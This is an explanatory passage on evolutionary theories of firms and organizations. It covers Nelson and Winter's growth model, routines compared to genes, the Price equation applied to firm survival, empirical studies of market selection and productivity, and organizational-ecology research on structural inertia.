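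The book's best-known model of economic growth draws on an earlier article, *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model* (Nelson, Winter and Schuette, 1976). Silverberg and Verspagen (1995), in *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth*, explain how it works. Each firm has a stock of capital and one technique, which fixes how much capital and labor it needs for each unit of output. All firms make the same product. Their capital and techniques determine how much they produce and how many workers they need, and the total demand for workers then determines the wage. The price of the product does not change, so firms affect one another through the wage. (In the book's model of a single industry, the price falls as output rises.)

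Suppose three firms each have $100 million of capital. The table gives their techniques and their returns on capital at two different wages.

| Firm | Capital per $1 million of output | Workers per $1 million of output | Return at a wage of $60,000 | Return at a wage of $75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | 10 | 20% | 12.5% |
| B | $2 million | 12 | 14% | 5% |
| C | $3 million | 7 | 19.3% | 15.8% |

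At the lower wage, firm A produces $50 million of output, pays its 500 workers $30 million and has $20 million left, a return of 20 percent. Nelson and Winter represented satisficing by having the model's firms search for a new technique only if their return is below 16 percent. Firms A and C therefore keep their techniques, while B searches.

Chance determines whether B tries to innovate or imitate. If it innovates, it looks for a technique that nobody has used yet, and it is more likely to find one similar to its own. If it imitates, its chance of finding a technique is proportional to that technique's share of total output, so it is more likely to find A's than C's. B adopts what it finds only if it expects a higher return, but it may misjudge how much capital and labor the technique needs. Outsiders also search, and one that finds a technique with an expected return above 16 percent has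 a 25 percent chance of entering the market.

Firms pay a fixed fraction of their profit to their owners and invest the rest. If the owners take 20 percent of profit and 4 percent of capital wears out each year, A's capital grows by 12 percent, C's by about 11.5 percent and B's by 7.2 percent. A firm's share of all capital therefore changes as follows:

new share = old share × (1 + its own growth) / (1 + average growth).

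Here B's share falls from 33.3 to 32.4 percent in a year. Biologists use the same kind of equation, the replicator equation, to describe natural selection. Growth rates change in this model because growing firms hire more workers and push up the wage. If the rates stayed constant, the fastest-growing firm's share would eventually approach 100 percent.

Suppose the wage reaches $75,000 before B has found anything better. B's profit is then just enough to pay its dividends and replace worn-out equipment, so B stops growing. C, which uses the least labor, now earns more than A and grows faster. The economy comes to use more capital per worker, as in Alchian's story about a wage increase, even though no firm has decided to replace workers with machines. A and C have also fallen below 16 percent, so they start searching too.

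Nelson and Winter tested whether an economy like this would resemble a real one. They ran the model 16 times, once for each combination of high and low values of four settings: how closely innovations resemble existing techniques, how often firms imitate, how much firms pay in dividends, and how strongly innovation favors saving labor. They compared the results with data the economist Robert Solow used in 1957 to study American growth in the first half of the twentieth century. Output, capital, labor and wages followed broadly similar paths in the model and the data.

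Solow had explained the data with a production function, which gives the most output an economy can produce from each combination of capital and labor. In his account, output per worker rises partly because firms move along this function by using more capital, and partly because technical progress shifts the function. Nelson and Winter's economy consists of firms with different techniques and has no such function. They concluded that economists could not reject an evolutionary theory by claiming that it cannot explain growth in the economy as a whole.

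The results support that modest conclusion, but they do not establish that the evolutionary explanation is right. Windrum (2004), in *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models*, objects that conventional growth models can reproduce the same data, and that researchers who built early evolutionary models rarely checked how much their results depended on the settings. Solow's side has a similar problem, since Silverberg and Verspagen note that a production function can fit aggregate data well even if it badly misdescribes the firms underneath. The differences between the 16 runs may be more useful, because they suggest further tests. For example, technical progress was faster when firms searched further from their current techniques, and slower when they paid higher dividends.

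### How far does a routine resemble a gene?

Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes because both carry features from one period to the next. The comparison is loose, as we can see from how a firm stores, copies, changes and loses a routine.

A routine is stored partly in the memories of the people who carry it out. In 1994 Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan published an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly played a cooperative game. The pairs became faster with practice, but their speed depended on how the experimenters presented the game as well as on its logical structure. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that the players had stored the routine in procedural memory, which holds skills such as riding a bicycle. In a company, one employee's action cues the next employee's, so no single person holds the whole routine.

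This makes routines difficult to copy. A competitor may obtain the written procedure, but Winter distinguishes that from what the staff actually do. A competitor that hires one employee gets only part of the routine. Copying is much easier in the growth model, where a successful imitator switches all of its equipment to the new technique at once and pays only for the search.

Firms also change routines on purpose. Firm B searched because its profit was too low, whereas genetic mutations do not arise because an organism needs them. Firm B can then keep any improvement it finds, and other firms can copy it. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life Lamarckian, and long ago rejected it as a general account of how organisms evolve. Silverberg and Verspagen see no reason to rule it out in an economy.

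Even so, managers cannot always change a routine when they want to. Nelson and Winter described routines as truces between groups with conflicting interests. Mark Zbaracki and Mark Bergen found an example in a field study of a manufacturer, published in 2010. Its marketing and sales staff handled small price adjustments without much trouble, but a large change in list prices brought their conflict into the open. A firm may therefore keep a poor routine because replacing it would revive the conflict. It can also lose a good routine when a few key people leave, even if the routine is written down in a manual.

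Hodgson and Knudsen think Darwin's principles apply despite these differences. Their position, generalized Darwinism, is that variation, inheritance and selection help explain change in any population whose members differ, pass on some of their features and are not equally successful. The economist Ulrich Witt, one of the main critics, accepts that human culture grew out of biological evolution but says it now changes in its own way, as people deliberately invent things and learn from one another. He worries that Darwinian terms draw attention away from invention. Other critics argue that managers try to predict what the market will reward before they change anything, so variation and selection are not separate processes.

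Hodgson and Knudsen answer the charge that they ignore human purposes by arguing that Darwin's principles do not require variation to be random. They add that intentions have causes too, which a full theory should explain. They also regard the principles as a framework that cannot explain any particular industry until researchers add the details, which means that the principles predict little by themselves.

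Whether selection or strategy better explains a change in an industry depends largely on how long routines last relative to how quickly firms grow and shrink. At the growth rates in the example, A would need about 16 years to become twice as large as B. If B kept its technique throughout, selection among firms would change the industry considerably. If B copied A after three years, A would be only 14 percent larger, and most of the industry's improvement would come from B's decision to change.

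### The people who carry out the routines

Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss raised a different objection in 2005. They argued that theories of routines explain what firms do by pointing to things that exist only at the level of the organization, when they should begin with individuals. On their view, if one firm has a better way of developing products than another, we should ask who works there, what those people want and what they chose to do.

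Winter replies that the 1982 book did begin with individuals, in a chapter on skills and habits that its critics never discussed. He regards Cohen and Bacdayan's experiment as a good model for connecting what individuals remember with what a group can do. He also accepts that people deliberately design many routines. But an action repeated often enough in the same circumstances becomes automatic, whether or not anyone originally planned it.

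This answer does more to explain why routines last than where they come from. Winter concedes that explaining how people combine their skills into a complex new routine is much harder than explaining how they keep an existing one going. Felin and Foss's objection is therefore strongest for new firms and firms going through a major change, which may have few established routines to explain what they do.

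### Planning where to look

In Nelson and Winter's theory, managers use foresight mainly when they search for new options. They cannot choose from a complete list, but they can decide where to look. Their experience and the firm's existing assets influence that decision. In large companies, employees usually handle familiar problems themselves and pass the rest up to their managers, who may search more widely.

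Suppose a manufacturer misses its profit target. Its managers first try to cut costs, then consider raising prices, and finally open an office in Washington to lobby for a tariff. They chose the office deliberately and expected it to raise profits. But they started looking only because profits were low, and they never compared the office with every other use of the money. Ten years later, its staff may be following the same yearly routine without anyone reconsidering it. If the office has helped the firm grow, selection has made a deliberately chosen routine more important in the industry.

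The growth model leaves out much of this foresight. Silverberg and Verspagen call its firms "completely unintelligent" because they never learn better ways to search or invest. They also find it odd that only dissatisfied firms search, and many real companies pay for research in good years.

Later models allow firms to learn. Windrum describes one by Murat Yildizoglu, in which some firms always spend the same fraction of their profit on research, while others adjust their spending based on their own and their rivals' results. In this model, the firms that adjusted found better research strategies, so selection favored them and they came to dominate the industry.

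Learning does not always help a firm survive. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes a "competency trap," in which a firm becomes skilled at something that suits present conditions and then does badly when they change. Its managers may have searched sensibly at every step, using what had worked before.

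## How strong is selection among real firms?

In Nelson and Winter's model, a good technique spreads because the firms that use it earn more and expand. How quickly it spreads among real firms depends on how much it helps and how long the firms keep it. In 1970, the American scientist George Price published an equation that combines these two factors. Biologists use it to study genes, but it applies to any population whose members differ.

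### The Price equation

Suppose that 40 of 100 firms have a Washington office, and that the office cuts a firm's chance of closing in any year from 10 percent to 5. That is a generous assumption about what lobbyists can do. After a year, on average, 38 of the 40 firms with an office and 54 of the 60 without one remain. The share with an office has risen from 40 percent to 41.3 percent (38 of 92).

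The Price equation splits a change like this into two parts:

change in the average trait = covariance of relative fitness and the trait + average change within the survivors.

In symbols,

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*/*w̄*, *z*) + E[(*w*/*w̄*)Δ*z*].

The trait *z* is 1 for a firm with an office and 0 for a firm without one. A firm's fitness *w* is 1 if it survives the year and 0 if it closes, and dividing by the average *w̄* gives its relative fitness. The covariance is positive if firms with the trait tend to have higher fitness. In the example it is 0.013, which accounts for the whole rise of 1.3 percentage points. The second term is zero because no surviving firm changed. If two of the 38 had closed their offices to save money, the second term would have been −0.022, more than canceling the year's selection, and the share would have fallen to 39.1 percent.

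Because the equation uses relative fitness, a trait that helps every firm equally does not spread. If a few steelmakers' lobbyists win a tariff that protects the whole industry, the other steelmakers benefit just as much without paying for the lobbying. Selection among steelmakers would then work slightly against lobbying.

### Can corporations inherit anything?

The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used the equation to argue that corporations do not evolve as organisms do. He was answering the view that competition for limited resources, among competitors that can pass on their traits, is enough for evolution. In his view, selection can build complex adaptations only if:

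- the units replicate;
- they differ substantially in their characteristics;
- they differ substantially in how much they reproduce;
- the same characteristics go on being linked to higher reproduction;
- offspring inherit those characteristics accurately over many generations;
- new units frequently make up a large part of the population;
- all of this continues through many rounds.

Corporations compete, die and sometimes spin off new corporations. But much of a company's character comes from its top officers, who cannot be copied into a spin-off. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after about four generations, selection cannot accumulate for longer than that. DNA is copied with roughly one error per hundred million letters, so a gene with a 3 percent advantage can take 768 generations to spread and still be intact for other genes to build on. Even if corporations copied themselves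 that accurately, selection would have had at most ten generations to work with so far, by Yudkowsky's estimate.

Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy removes less competent corporations, so the survivors are more competent as a group than all the corporations that have ever existed. He compares them to stars. We are less likely to see stars that explode soon after forming, but long-lived stars do not pass their longevity on to new ones, so nobody expects a star to contain intricate machinery for burning longer. We can measure the effect of a filter in bits of information. Removing seven firms out of eight supplies three bits, because picking one thing out of eight takes three yes-or-no answers. A complex feature of a company may take hundreds of bits to specify. Yudkowsky thinks that people supply nearly all of these when they design the feature, and that bankruptcy adds only a few.

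Readers objected in the comments that ideas can spread without corporations reproducing, because one firm can copy another. One cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which describes markets as selecting business plans rather than corporations. Another doubted that people copy business plans very accurately. Copying can also be slow. A third reader complained that few American manufacturers had adopted the statistical quality control that W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted for decades.

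Yudkowsky's argument is about complex adaptations, but much of the behavior that organizations share is simple. Selection could hardly have produced Intel's process for making microprocessors, but a tendency to expand or an office in Washington doesn't require a long series of improvements. If some firms already have such a trait and it helps them survive, it can become common simply because firms without it fail more often. How common it becomes, and how quickly, depends on how strong selection is.

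### Forty-eight years, or never

Return to the 100 firms, and assume that none of them ever opens or closes an office and that no new firms enter. Each year the ratio of firms with an office to firms without one is multiplied by 0.95/0.90. It starts at 40 to 60 and must rise 13.5-fold to reach 90 to 10, which takes

ln 13.5 / ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 48 years.

By then, selection by failure alone has made the trait nearly universal, but fewer than 4 of the original 100 firms are left.

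In most industries new firms replace the ones that close. If 40 percent of newcomers have an office, as in the original mix, the share *p* stops rising when as many offices arrive as disappear:

0.4 × [0.05*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)] = 0.05*p*.

The share of firms with an office settles at 4/7, or about 57 percent. At that point about seven firms close each year and seven new ones open, and just under three in each group have an office. Having an office still halves a firm's chance of closing, but more than two firms in five will lack one however long we wait.

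The result changes again if new firms imitate existing ones, so that they are as likely to have offices as the firms already in business when they enter. The share then reaches 90 percent after about 52 years, with 100 firms still in business. This imitation provides the inheritance that Yudkowsky found missing. The outcome therefore depends as much on what founders copy as on which old firms fail.

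### Do better firms outgrow worse ones?

Researchers usually cannot observe every trait that might help a firm survive, so they study productivity, or how much a firm produces from given inputs. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that unproductive firms are not rare. They would soon become rare if the market selection hypothesis held in a simple form. In a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. The gaps also last, and a producer typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its lead from one year to the next. Still, more productive firms survive more often in almost every country and industry that economists have studied.

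Some of these gaps come from practices that owners could change. In an experiment that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2013, consultants gave Indian textile plants free help with basic management, such as maintaining machines, recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with the control plants, and within three years the firms that received help had opened more plants. Many owners had not known of the practices or had not believed they would be profitable. Competition had not yet closed these firms or made them improve, and the experiment could not show whether it eventually would have, because the consultants intervened first.

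To compare the two processes across a whole industry, economists divide the growth of its average productivity into four parts. Existing firms improve (the "within" part), more productive firms gain market share from less productive ones (the "between" part), new firms enter, and old ones exit. For existing firms, the formula is

change in average productivity = Σ(average share × change in productivity) + Σ(change in share × average productivity).

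Suppose an industry has two firms, each with half the workers. Firm A produces $100,000 per worker and firm B produces $80,000. A year later, A produces $110,000 per worker and has 55 percent of the workers, while B produces $84,000 and has 45 percent. Average productivity has risen by $8,300. The within part is 0.525 × $10,000 + 0.475 × $4,000 = $7,150, and the between part is the remaining $1,150, or 14 percent. The between part measures selection among existing firms and the within part measures change inside them, so they correspond closely to the two terms of the Price equation.

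*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) made this calculation for about 36,000 manufacturers in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In the median industry, the between part contributed 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and −1 percent in Germany, where workers moved slightly toward less productive firms. Selection was not consistently stronger in the United States and Britain, which have a reputation for freer markets, or in particular industries. In textiles, for example, the between part contributed 57 percent in France but was negative in the other three countries. Most economic models still assume that only the best firms survive (Fontanelli, 2023, *Theories of market selection*).

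The within-firm part includes improvements that managers copied or stumbled on as well as those they planned, so it does not measure planning alone and may even include selection among routines.

Another approach is to measure how well productivity or profit predicts a firm's growth. The table gives the share of the variation in sales growth that each accounts for. If productivity accounted for 100 percent, knowing a firm's productivity would be enough to predict its growth exactly.

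| Study | Firms | Variation due to productivity | Variation due to profitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottazzi and colleagues (2010) | Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees | Usually below 5%, most often below 3% | About 5% in most industries |
| Dosi and colleagues (2015) | French, German, British and American manufacturers | 14–19% | Not examined |
| Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) | American firms that opened in 2004 | 19–21% | About 1.4% |

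*Corporate performances and market selection*, by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, reports the lowest figures. Its method attributes a firm's lasting advantages to the firm itself, even when the advantage is high productivity. Dosi and colleagues changed the method partly to correct this. Even by the higher figures, other causes account for about four-fifths of the variation.

Bottazzi and colleagues found that productive firms tend to be more profitable but, more surprisingly, that profitable firms do not grow much faster than others. This supports Winter's objection to Friedman that firms may not spend their profits on expansion, and it contradicts the link between profit and growth that the evolutionary models depend on.

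The link between productivity and growth also differs from the one in the models. In Nelson and Winter's economy, a firm that is more productive than its rivals keeps growing faster, even if its productivity stays the same. In the 2015 data, nearly all the predictive power came from changes in productivity, so firms tended to grow in the year they improved, while those that had been productive all along had little advantage. Part of this link may not be selection. If a factory gets a large order and fills it without hiring, its sales and its output per worker rise together. Dosi and colleagues think that such effects, if anything, make the link look stronger than it is.

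Productivity levels matter more for survival. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) used a survey that followed new American firms for their first eight years. Each year 9.1 percent of the least productive fifth closed, compared with 4.3 percent of the most productive fifth, close to the 10 and 5 percent in the Washington example. Yet productivity accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in which firms closed, and profitability for less than 1 percent. The year, industry and state together accounted for about 40 percent. Almost 29 percent of the firms that closed were among the most productive two-fifths.

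Such low percentages can understate the effect of selection over long periods. In the Washington example, having an office accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in which firms close in the first year, because most firms survive with or without one and chance decides much of which others close. Yet the same advantage would raise the share of firms with an office from 40 to 90 percent in 48 years if firms kept the trait and newcomers did not dilute it. A productivity lead may not last long enough to have such an effect. If a firm keeps at most 80 percent of its lead from each year to the next, at most about a tenth is left after ten years. Leads may last longer in some places, since Bottazzi and colleagues found that output per worker was highly persistent in Italy and France.

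The studies may also miss selection because they compare firms, while customers choose between products, and firms in one official industry often sell quite different things. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri cite research by Uwe Cantner and colleagues on compact cars in Germany. When the researchers measured fitness by the cars' features and prices, the car models' market shares changed as the replicator equation predicts.

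### When new shops replace old ones

The 2015 calculation omits entry and exit, because the data did not show whether a firm had closed or its figures were missing. This omission could be large. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, review evidence that more than one in ten American jobs disappears each year while a similar number of new ones appear, mostly within the same narrow industries. Plants that open or close account for 15 to 20 percent of these changes over one year, but about 40 percent over five.

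The contribution of entry and exit to productivity also grows with time. Foster and colleagues attribute this to both selection and learning, because weak newcomers take years to fail and good ones take years to reach their full productivity. They warn that the measured contribution of reallocation varies with the industry, the period and the formula, so a figure of 10 percent for one decade of manufacturing is not a general measure of the strength of selection.

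The result for American retailing in the 1990s was very different. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that virtually all the growth in output per worker came from productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed.

This evidence, which looks like the strongest case for selection, is about stores rather than firms. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan report in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the research, that much of the movement between stores took place inside the same firm. If a chain closes a cramped downtown store and opens an efficient one by the highway, a table of stores records an exit and an entry, but the chain has survived and adapted, and someone at headquarters probably planned the move.

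### Four thousand car dealers and two contracts

It is hard to tell from a firm's productivity whether its manager made a mistake, because productivity has so many causes. Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, studied a decision for which they could calculate the right answer. They followed 4,170 American dealerships of one car manufacturer from 2017 to 2019. Each year the manufacturer offered the dealers two bonus contracts, one with a $40,000 fee and one with a $20,000 fee, and dealers could choose one or decline both. The table gives a typical schedule from 2017.

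| Month's sales compared with the same month a year earlier | Bonus per vehicle, $40,000 contract | Bonus per vehicle, $20,000 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Below 95% | None | None |
| 95–100% | $100 | $50 |
| 100–106% | $200 | $150 |
| 106–120% | $500 | $350 |
| Above 120% | $600 | $400 |

The bonus applied to every vehicle the dealer sold that month. A dealer whose sales were always 106 to 120 percent of the previous year's would earn an extra $150 per vehicle under the expensive contract, and recover the extra $20,000 by selling 134 vehicles in the year. At 100 to 106 percent, the dealer would need to sell 400. In 2018 and 2019 the choice was easier, because the expensive contract doubled the bonuses and the costs. If the cheap contract made any profit, the expensive one made twice as much. A dealer who understood this could prefer the cheap one only out of caution.

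Huffman and colleagues used each participating dealer's actual sales to calculate what the other choices would have paid. In 20 percent of cases, counting each dealer once a year, another choice would have paid more. These mistakes cost an average of $18,453 a year. The most common mistake was taking the cheap contract when the expensive one would have paid more.

Many of the mistakes were predictable, even though dealers had to choose a contract before they knew their sales. Among dealers who lost $50,000 to $60,000 by taking the cheap contract, the typical one would have needed to expect sales to fall by more than 27 percent to justify that choice. Sales fell that much in fewer than 5 percent of cases. Dealers rarely made this mistake when it would have cost them $100,000 or more.

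Competition reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. About 12 percent of dealers chose the wrong contract in markets where the largest dealer had about 4 percent of local sales, compared with 23 percent in markets where the largest had about 72 percent. Individual dealers also made fewer mistakes when their markets became more competitive.

Competition seems to have worked mainly by improving the decisions of dealers that stayed, rather than by driving careless ones out of business. When Huffman and colleagues left out all 461 dealerships that exited during the three years, their estimates of this pattern hardly changed. Dealers in more competitive markets also did not exit noticeably more often. The researchers suspect that competition made managers pay more attention, but they had no data on what the managers were thinking. They note that Matthew Backus reached a similar conclusion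 in 2020 about ready-mix concrete producers, whose productivity rose with competition because of changes inside firms.

Three years is a short time to look for selection. If dealers prone to the mistake closed at a rate of 7 percent a year and others at 3.5 percent, with no learning and no new entrants, the mistake rate would fall from 20 percent to only 18.3 percent in three years, a change that a study could easily miss. Over thirty years, it would fall to less than 8 percent.

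Earlier selection could also explain part of the difference between markets. A competitive city may have had few careless dealers in 2017 because others had already closed years before. Excluding dealers that closed later does not correct for this, but comparing each dealer with itself as its market changes does. The evidence that dealers improve therefore comes mainly from those comparisons, which are less precise, with only two of the four measures of competition giving a clear result in the full sample. Huffman and colleagues add that studying only the survivors probably overstates how much dealers in general improve, because those that closed may have been the ones that could not improve.

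New dealers chose wrongly 33 percent of the time, and established dealers 20 percent. Selection could produce this gap even without learning. If newcomers always made the mistake at the 33 percent rate, no dealer ever learned, and dealers who made it closed twice as often as the rest, the rate among all dealers would eventually settle at about 20 percent.

A simpler reason to doubt that selection had much effect here is that the average mistake was small relative to profit. Manufacturers' bonuses typically provide 15 to 20 percent of a dealership's gross profit, and the average dealer on these contracts received $298,265 a year in bonuses. By that rough measure, the average mistake cost about 1 percent of gross profit. Few dealerships are so close to failure that losing 1 percent would close them, but an attentive manager would want the money back.

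## Do organizations change, or are they replaced?

Competition improved the car dealers' choices mainly by leading the dealers that stayed in business to switch contracts. But a dealer can do that with a signature. A company that wants to change what it makes or whom it serves has to retrain people, replace equipment and win new customers, and some sociologists think few companies manage this in time. They think industries change mostly because new organizations replace old ones.

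In 1977, when most research on organizations assumed that managers notice changes around them and adjust, Hannan and Freeman gave several reasons to doubt it. A company cannot easily recover what it has spent on a factory or on training. Its leaders hear only part of what is going on, and a reorganization usually threatens some department, which will fight it. Laws can keep a company out of a new market, and customers who trust it as one kind of business may not trust it as another. Hannan and Freeman's models, borrowed from ecology, explain how common each kind of organization is by how often such organizations start and fail. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, say the field's main tenet is that organizations find it hard to change once they exist, so populations of them change largely through births and deaths.

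American brewing seems to be a case of replacement, at least by number of breweries. Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, describes a count that he and Anand Swaminathan made of the breweries operating in late 1989. Of 200 breweries, 25 were mass producers, 71 were microbreweries and 104 were brewpubs, which sell their beer where they brew it. Microbreweries and brewpubs had only recently emerged, and they made up seven in eight breweries but together sold very little beer. An economist objected that they did not even compete with the mass producers. Ecologists count every organization once, while the productivity studies weight firms by their size, so an industry can look transformed in a count of firms and almost unchanged in a table of sales.

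Carroll defends counting small firms because nobody knows in advance which of them will matter. A study of the car industry that left out makers of fewer than ten cars a year would miss the early years of Buick and Packard. Still, the best-known model in organizational ecology explains how the number of organizations in a population rises and falls by assuming that change comes mainly through replacement. The model predicts those numbers successfully, but this is only weak evidence for the assumption, because the numbers do not record what each organization was doing.

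### How selection could make organizations rigid

Hannan and Freeman assumed in 1977 that organizations resist change, and in 1984 they argued that selection produces this resistance. They reasoned that customers, investors and employees often want reliability from an organization more than efficiency. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, illustrate this with Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed a seat to everyone who turned up for its shuttle. On June 12, 1961, it brought out an extra aircraft for a single passenger. People also want organizations to account for what they do. A hospital has to show that licensed doctors followed accepted procedures, even when the patient does not recover.

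To be reliable and accountable, an organization needs a structure that stays much the same from day to day. It gets this by formalizing its goals and turning its work into routines. But both also make the organization harder to change, partly because its members defend arrangements that suit them. If selection removes organizations that are unreliable or cannot account for themselves, the survivors will tend to be hard to change.

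Suppose an industry starts with 50 steady firms, which never reorganize, and 50 restless ones, which reorganize every fourth year. Any firm has a 5 percent chance of failing in an ordinary year, and reorganizing raises this to 15 percent for that year. After 20 years, about 18 steady firms and 10 restless ones are left, so the share of steady firms has risen from 50 to 64 percent. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, prove more generally that, under their assumptions, the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time.

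In the 1984 theory, an organization has structural inertia if it changes more slowly than its environment. A company that takes five years to reorganize is inert if its market changes every two years, but not if its market changes every twenty. The theory applies mainly to four core features: an organization's stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and the kinds of customers it serves. Peripheral features, such as joint ventures with other companies, should be easier and safer to change.

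Several predictions follow. Older organizations should change their core features less often, because they have had more time to settle into routines. They should also fail less often, because they have become more reliable. Large organizations should change less too, although Hannan and Freeman found the effect of size harder to determine. An organization that changes a core feature should face a higher risk of failure, at least for a time, because it gives up some of the reliability that helped it survive. The risk should be greater in complex organizations, where a change in one department forces changes in others and so prolongs the reorganization. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (2002), Hannan, Polos and Carroll derive a similar result, that the risk of failure rises with the time an organization spends reorganizing.

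The argument depends on managers having little foresight. Hannan and Freeman thought that in a very uncertain world, attempts to adapt are "essentially random with respect to future value." If so, reorganizing disrupts a firm and, on average, brings it no benefit. If managers can foresee even part of what will work, the benefits may outweigh the disruption, and selection could favor firms that change.

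### Managers who choose their surroundings

The British organization theorist John Child had already defended a larger role for managers in 1972, when many researchers believed that an organization's size, technology and market largely determined its structure. Child argued that the people in power have what he called strategic choice. They can often choose among several workable structures, and may pick one because it protects their own position. They also decide which markets to enter and what level of performance is good enough. A steelmaker that loses sales to imports, for example, can cut costs, move into specialty steel, lobby for a tariff or accept lower profits.

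In *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, Astley and Van de Ven (1983) classified both positions, along with the field's other theories, by whether they concern single organizations or whole populations, and by whether they explain behavior by outside constraints or by people's choices.

| | Constraints explain behavior | Choices explain behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Single organizations | System-structural view: managers react to outside changes | Strategic choice: managers act first and reshape their surroundings |
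| Populations of organizations | Natural selection: managers make little difference | Collective action: managers negotiate with other organizations |

The natural selection box also includes some theories about big business. The historian Alfred Chandler and the economist Oliver Williamson explained the rise of large corporations by their efficiency in coordinating work. Astley and Van de Ven read this explanation as attributing the rise to economic forces rather than managers' strategies.

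Astley and Van de Ven thought that opposing views could describe different sides of the same organization without refuting each other. *Explaining Development and Change in Organizations* (Van de Ven and Poole, 1995) later classified evolution and the pursuit of goals as separate causes of change that can combine. That is reasonable for such broad perspectives, but the 1984 theory also implies that established organizations rarely change their core features, and that those that do are more likely to fail. A believer in strategic choice would doubt both of these narrower claims, and researchers can check them against records of real organizations.

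### Airlines, newspapers and savings banks

Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985. The government controlled which airlines could enter the industry and what they charged until October 1978, when it removed those controls. The researchers looked at changes in what an airline carried, such as a passenger line taking on cargo, and in how far it had diversified into other businesses. They recorded 89 such changes and 62 failures, counting takeovers as failures.

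Contrary to the theory, none of the changes had a statistically significant effect on failure. But the study could have missed a sizable effect because the changes were rare, with airlines retreating from diversification, for instance, only ten times. Older airlines were less likely to make two of the four kinds of change. The evidence on size was weak.

The researchers also found that after 1978 airlines became less likely either to diversify or to retreat from diversification. They counted this against the theory, which they took to predict more change when the environment changes. But the finding can also be read as support for the theory, because a company that keeps its strategy through such an upheaval is inert by Hannan and Freeman's own definition. Meanwhile, the numbers of new airlines and of failures both rose sharply, although the failure rate did not. This suggests that new airlines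 accounted for much of the industry's adjustment.

Other early studies gave mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey report that Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker (1986) examined four core changes in voluntary organizations in Toronto. Changing service area or sponsor made failure more likely, but changing goals or structure did not. Older voluntary organizations in the city changed more often than young ones, as did older day care centers, although the theory predicts the opposite. Both kinds of organization were fairly new at the time, so even the oldest may not have been old enough to become rigid.

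Evidence from newspapers supports the theory better. Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993), in *Resetting The Clock*, studied 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years and found that a newspaper's risk of failure rose immediately after a change and then declined. New organizations often fail, since their members are still learning their jobs and their customers do not yet know them. The title refers to the idea that a newspaper that changes is in some ways new again and faces that risk again.

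Savings and loan associations in California had put most of their money into long-term home loans at fixed interest rates, and they lost heavily when the rates they had to pay depositors rose around 1980. New laws then let them enter other markets. Heather Haveman found in 1992 that, under these conditions, moving into new markets could improve both their finances and their chances of survival, especially when the new business was close to what they already knew. Haveman (1993), in *Organizational Size and Change*, found that larger associations were more likely to expand into new markets on three of the seven measures she studied, perhaps because they had money to spare, whereas the theory predicts that they should have been slower.

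Shareholders owned some of these associations, and the rest were mutuals, which have no shareholders. *Governance Form and Organizational Adaptation* compares how the two kinds responded in the 1980s. Mutuals were slightly less likely to move away from home lending but were "in no sense inertial". Most of these associations could therefore change, although the mutuals, which changed a little less, performed better overall.

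In 1995, William Barnett and Glenn Carroll suggested a way to reconcile such findings. They separated the effect of what an organization changes into (content) from the effect of going through the change (process). Suppose a lender has an 8 percent chance of failing each year. If it moves to a safer market, the disruption raises this to 18 percent for the first year, after which it falls to 4 percent. After three years, the lender is less likely to have survived than if it had stayed (76 percent against 78). After four years it is slightly more likely to have survived, and after ten years its chance of having survived is 57 percent, against 43 if it had stayed. A researcher who followed the lender for only two years would therefore conclude that moving had reduced its chance of survival.

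The distinction helps explain why a change can be harmful at first and useful later, but the evidence for early harm is mixed. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, cite three studies that found the expected short-term harm and three that found the opposite. They suspect that many of these results are wrong because firms differ in ways that researchers have not measured. If only prosperous firms can afford to expand their product lines, expansion will seem to help firms even if it hurts them. If firms replace their chief executives mostly when they are in trouble, replacement will look more harmful than it is.

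The same problem affects a finding about momentum. Kelly and Amburgey found that an airline that had made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again, and concluded that changing makes further change easier. But this pattern would also appear if some firms were always more likely to change than others, even if changing had no effect on later changes. Suppose half of all firms have a 5 percent chance of reorganizing in any year and the other half have a 45 percent chance, whatever they did before. Nine in ten of the firms that reorganize this year will belong to the second group, so about 41 percent of the firms that reorganize this year will do so again next year, compared with about 20 percent of the rest.

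One remedy is to compare each firm with itself before and after a change. Beck and colleagues did this with data that included the growth of 1,380 young firms in and around Munich, and their results differed greatly from those of the usual method. In 2008 the same three researchers reported that past changes made further change less likely, once they allowed for lasting differences between organizations. Their method cannot correct the studies of survival, because a firm fails only once and nobody can compare its own failure rate before and after a change.

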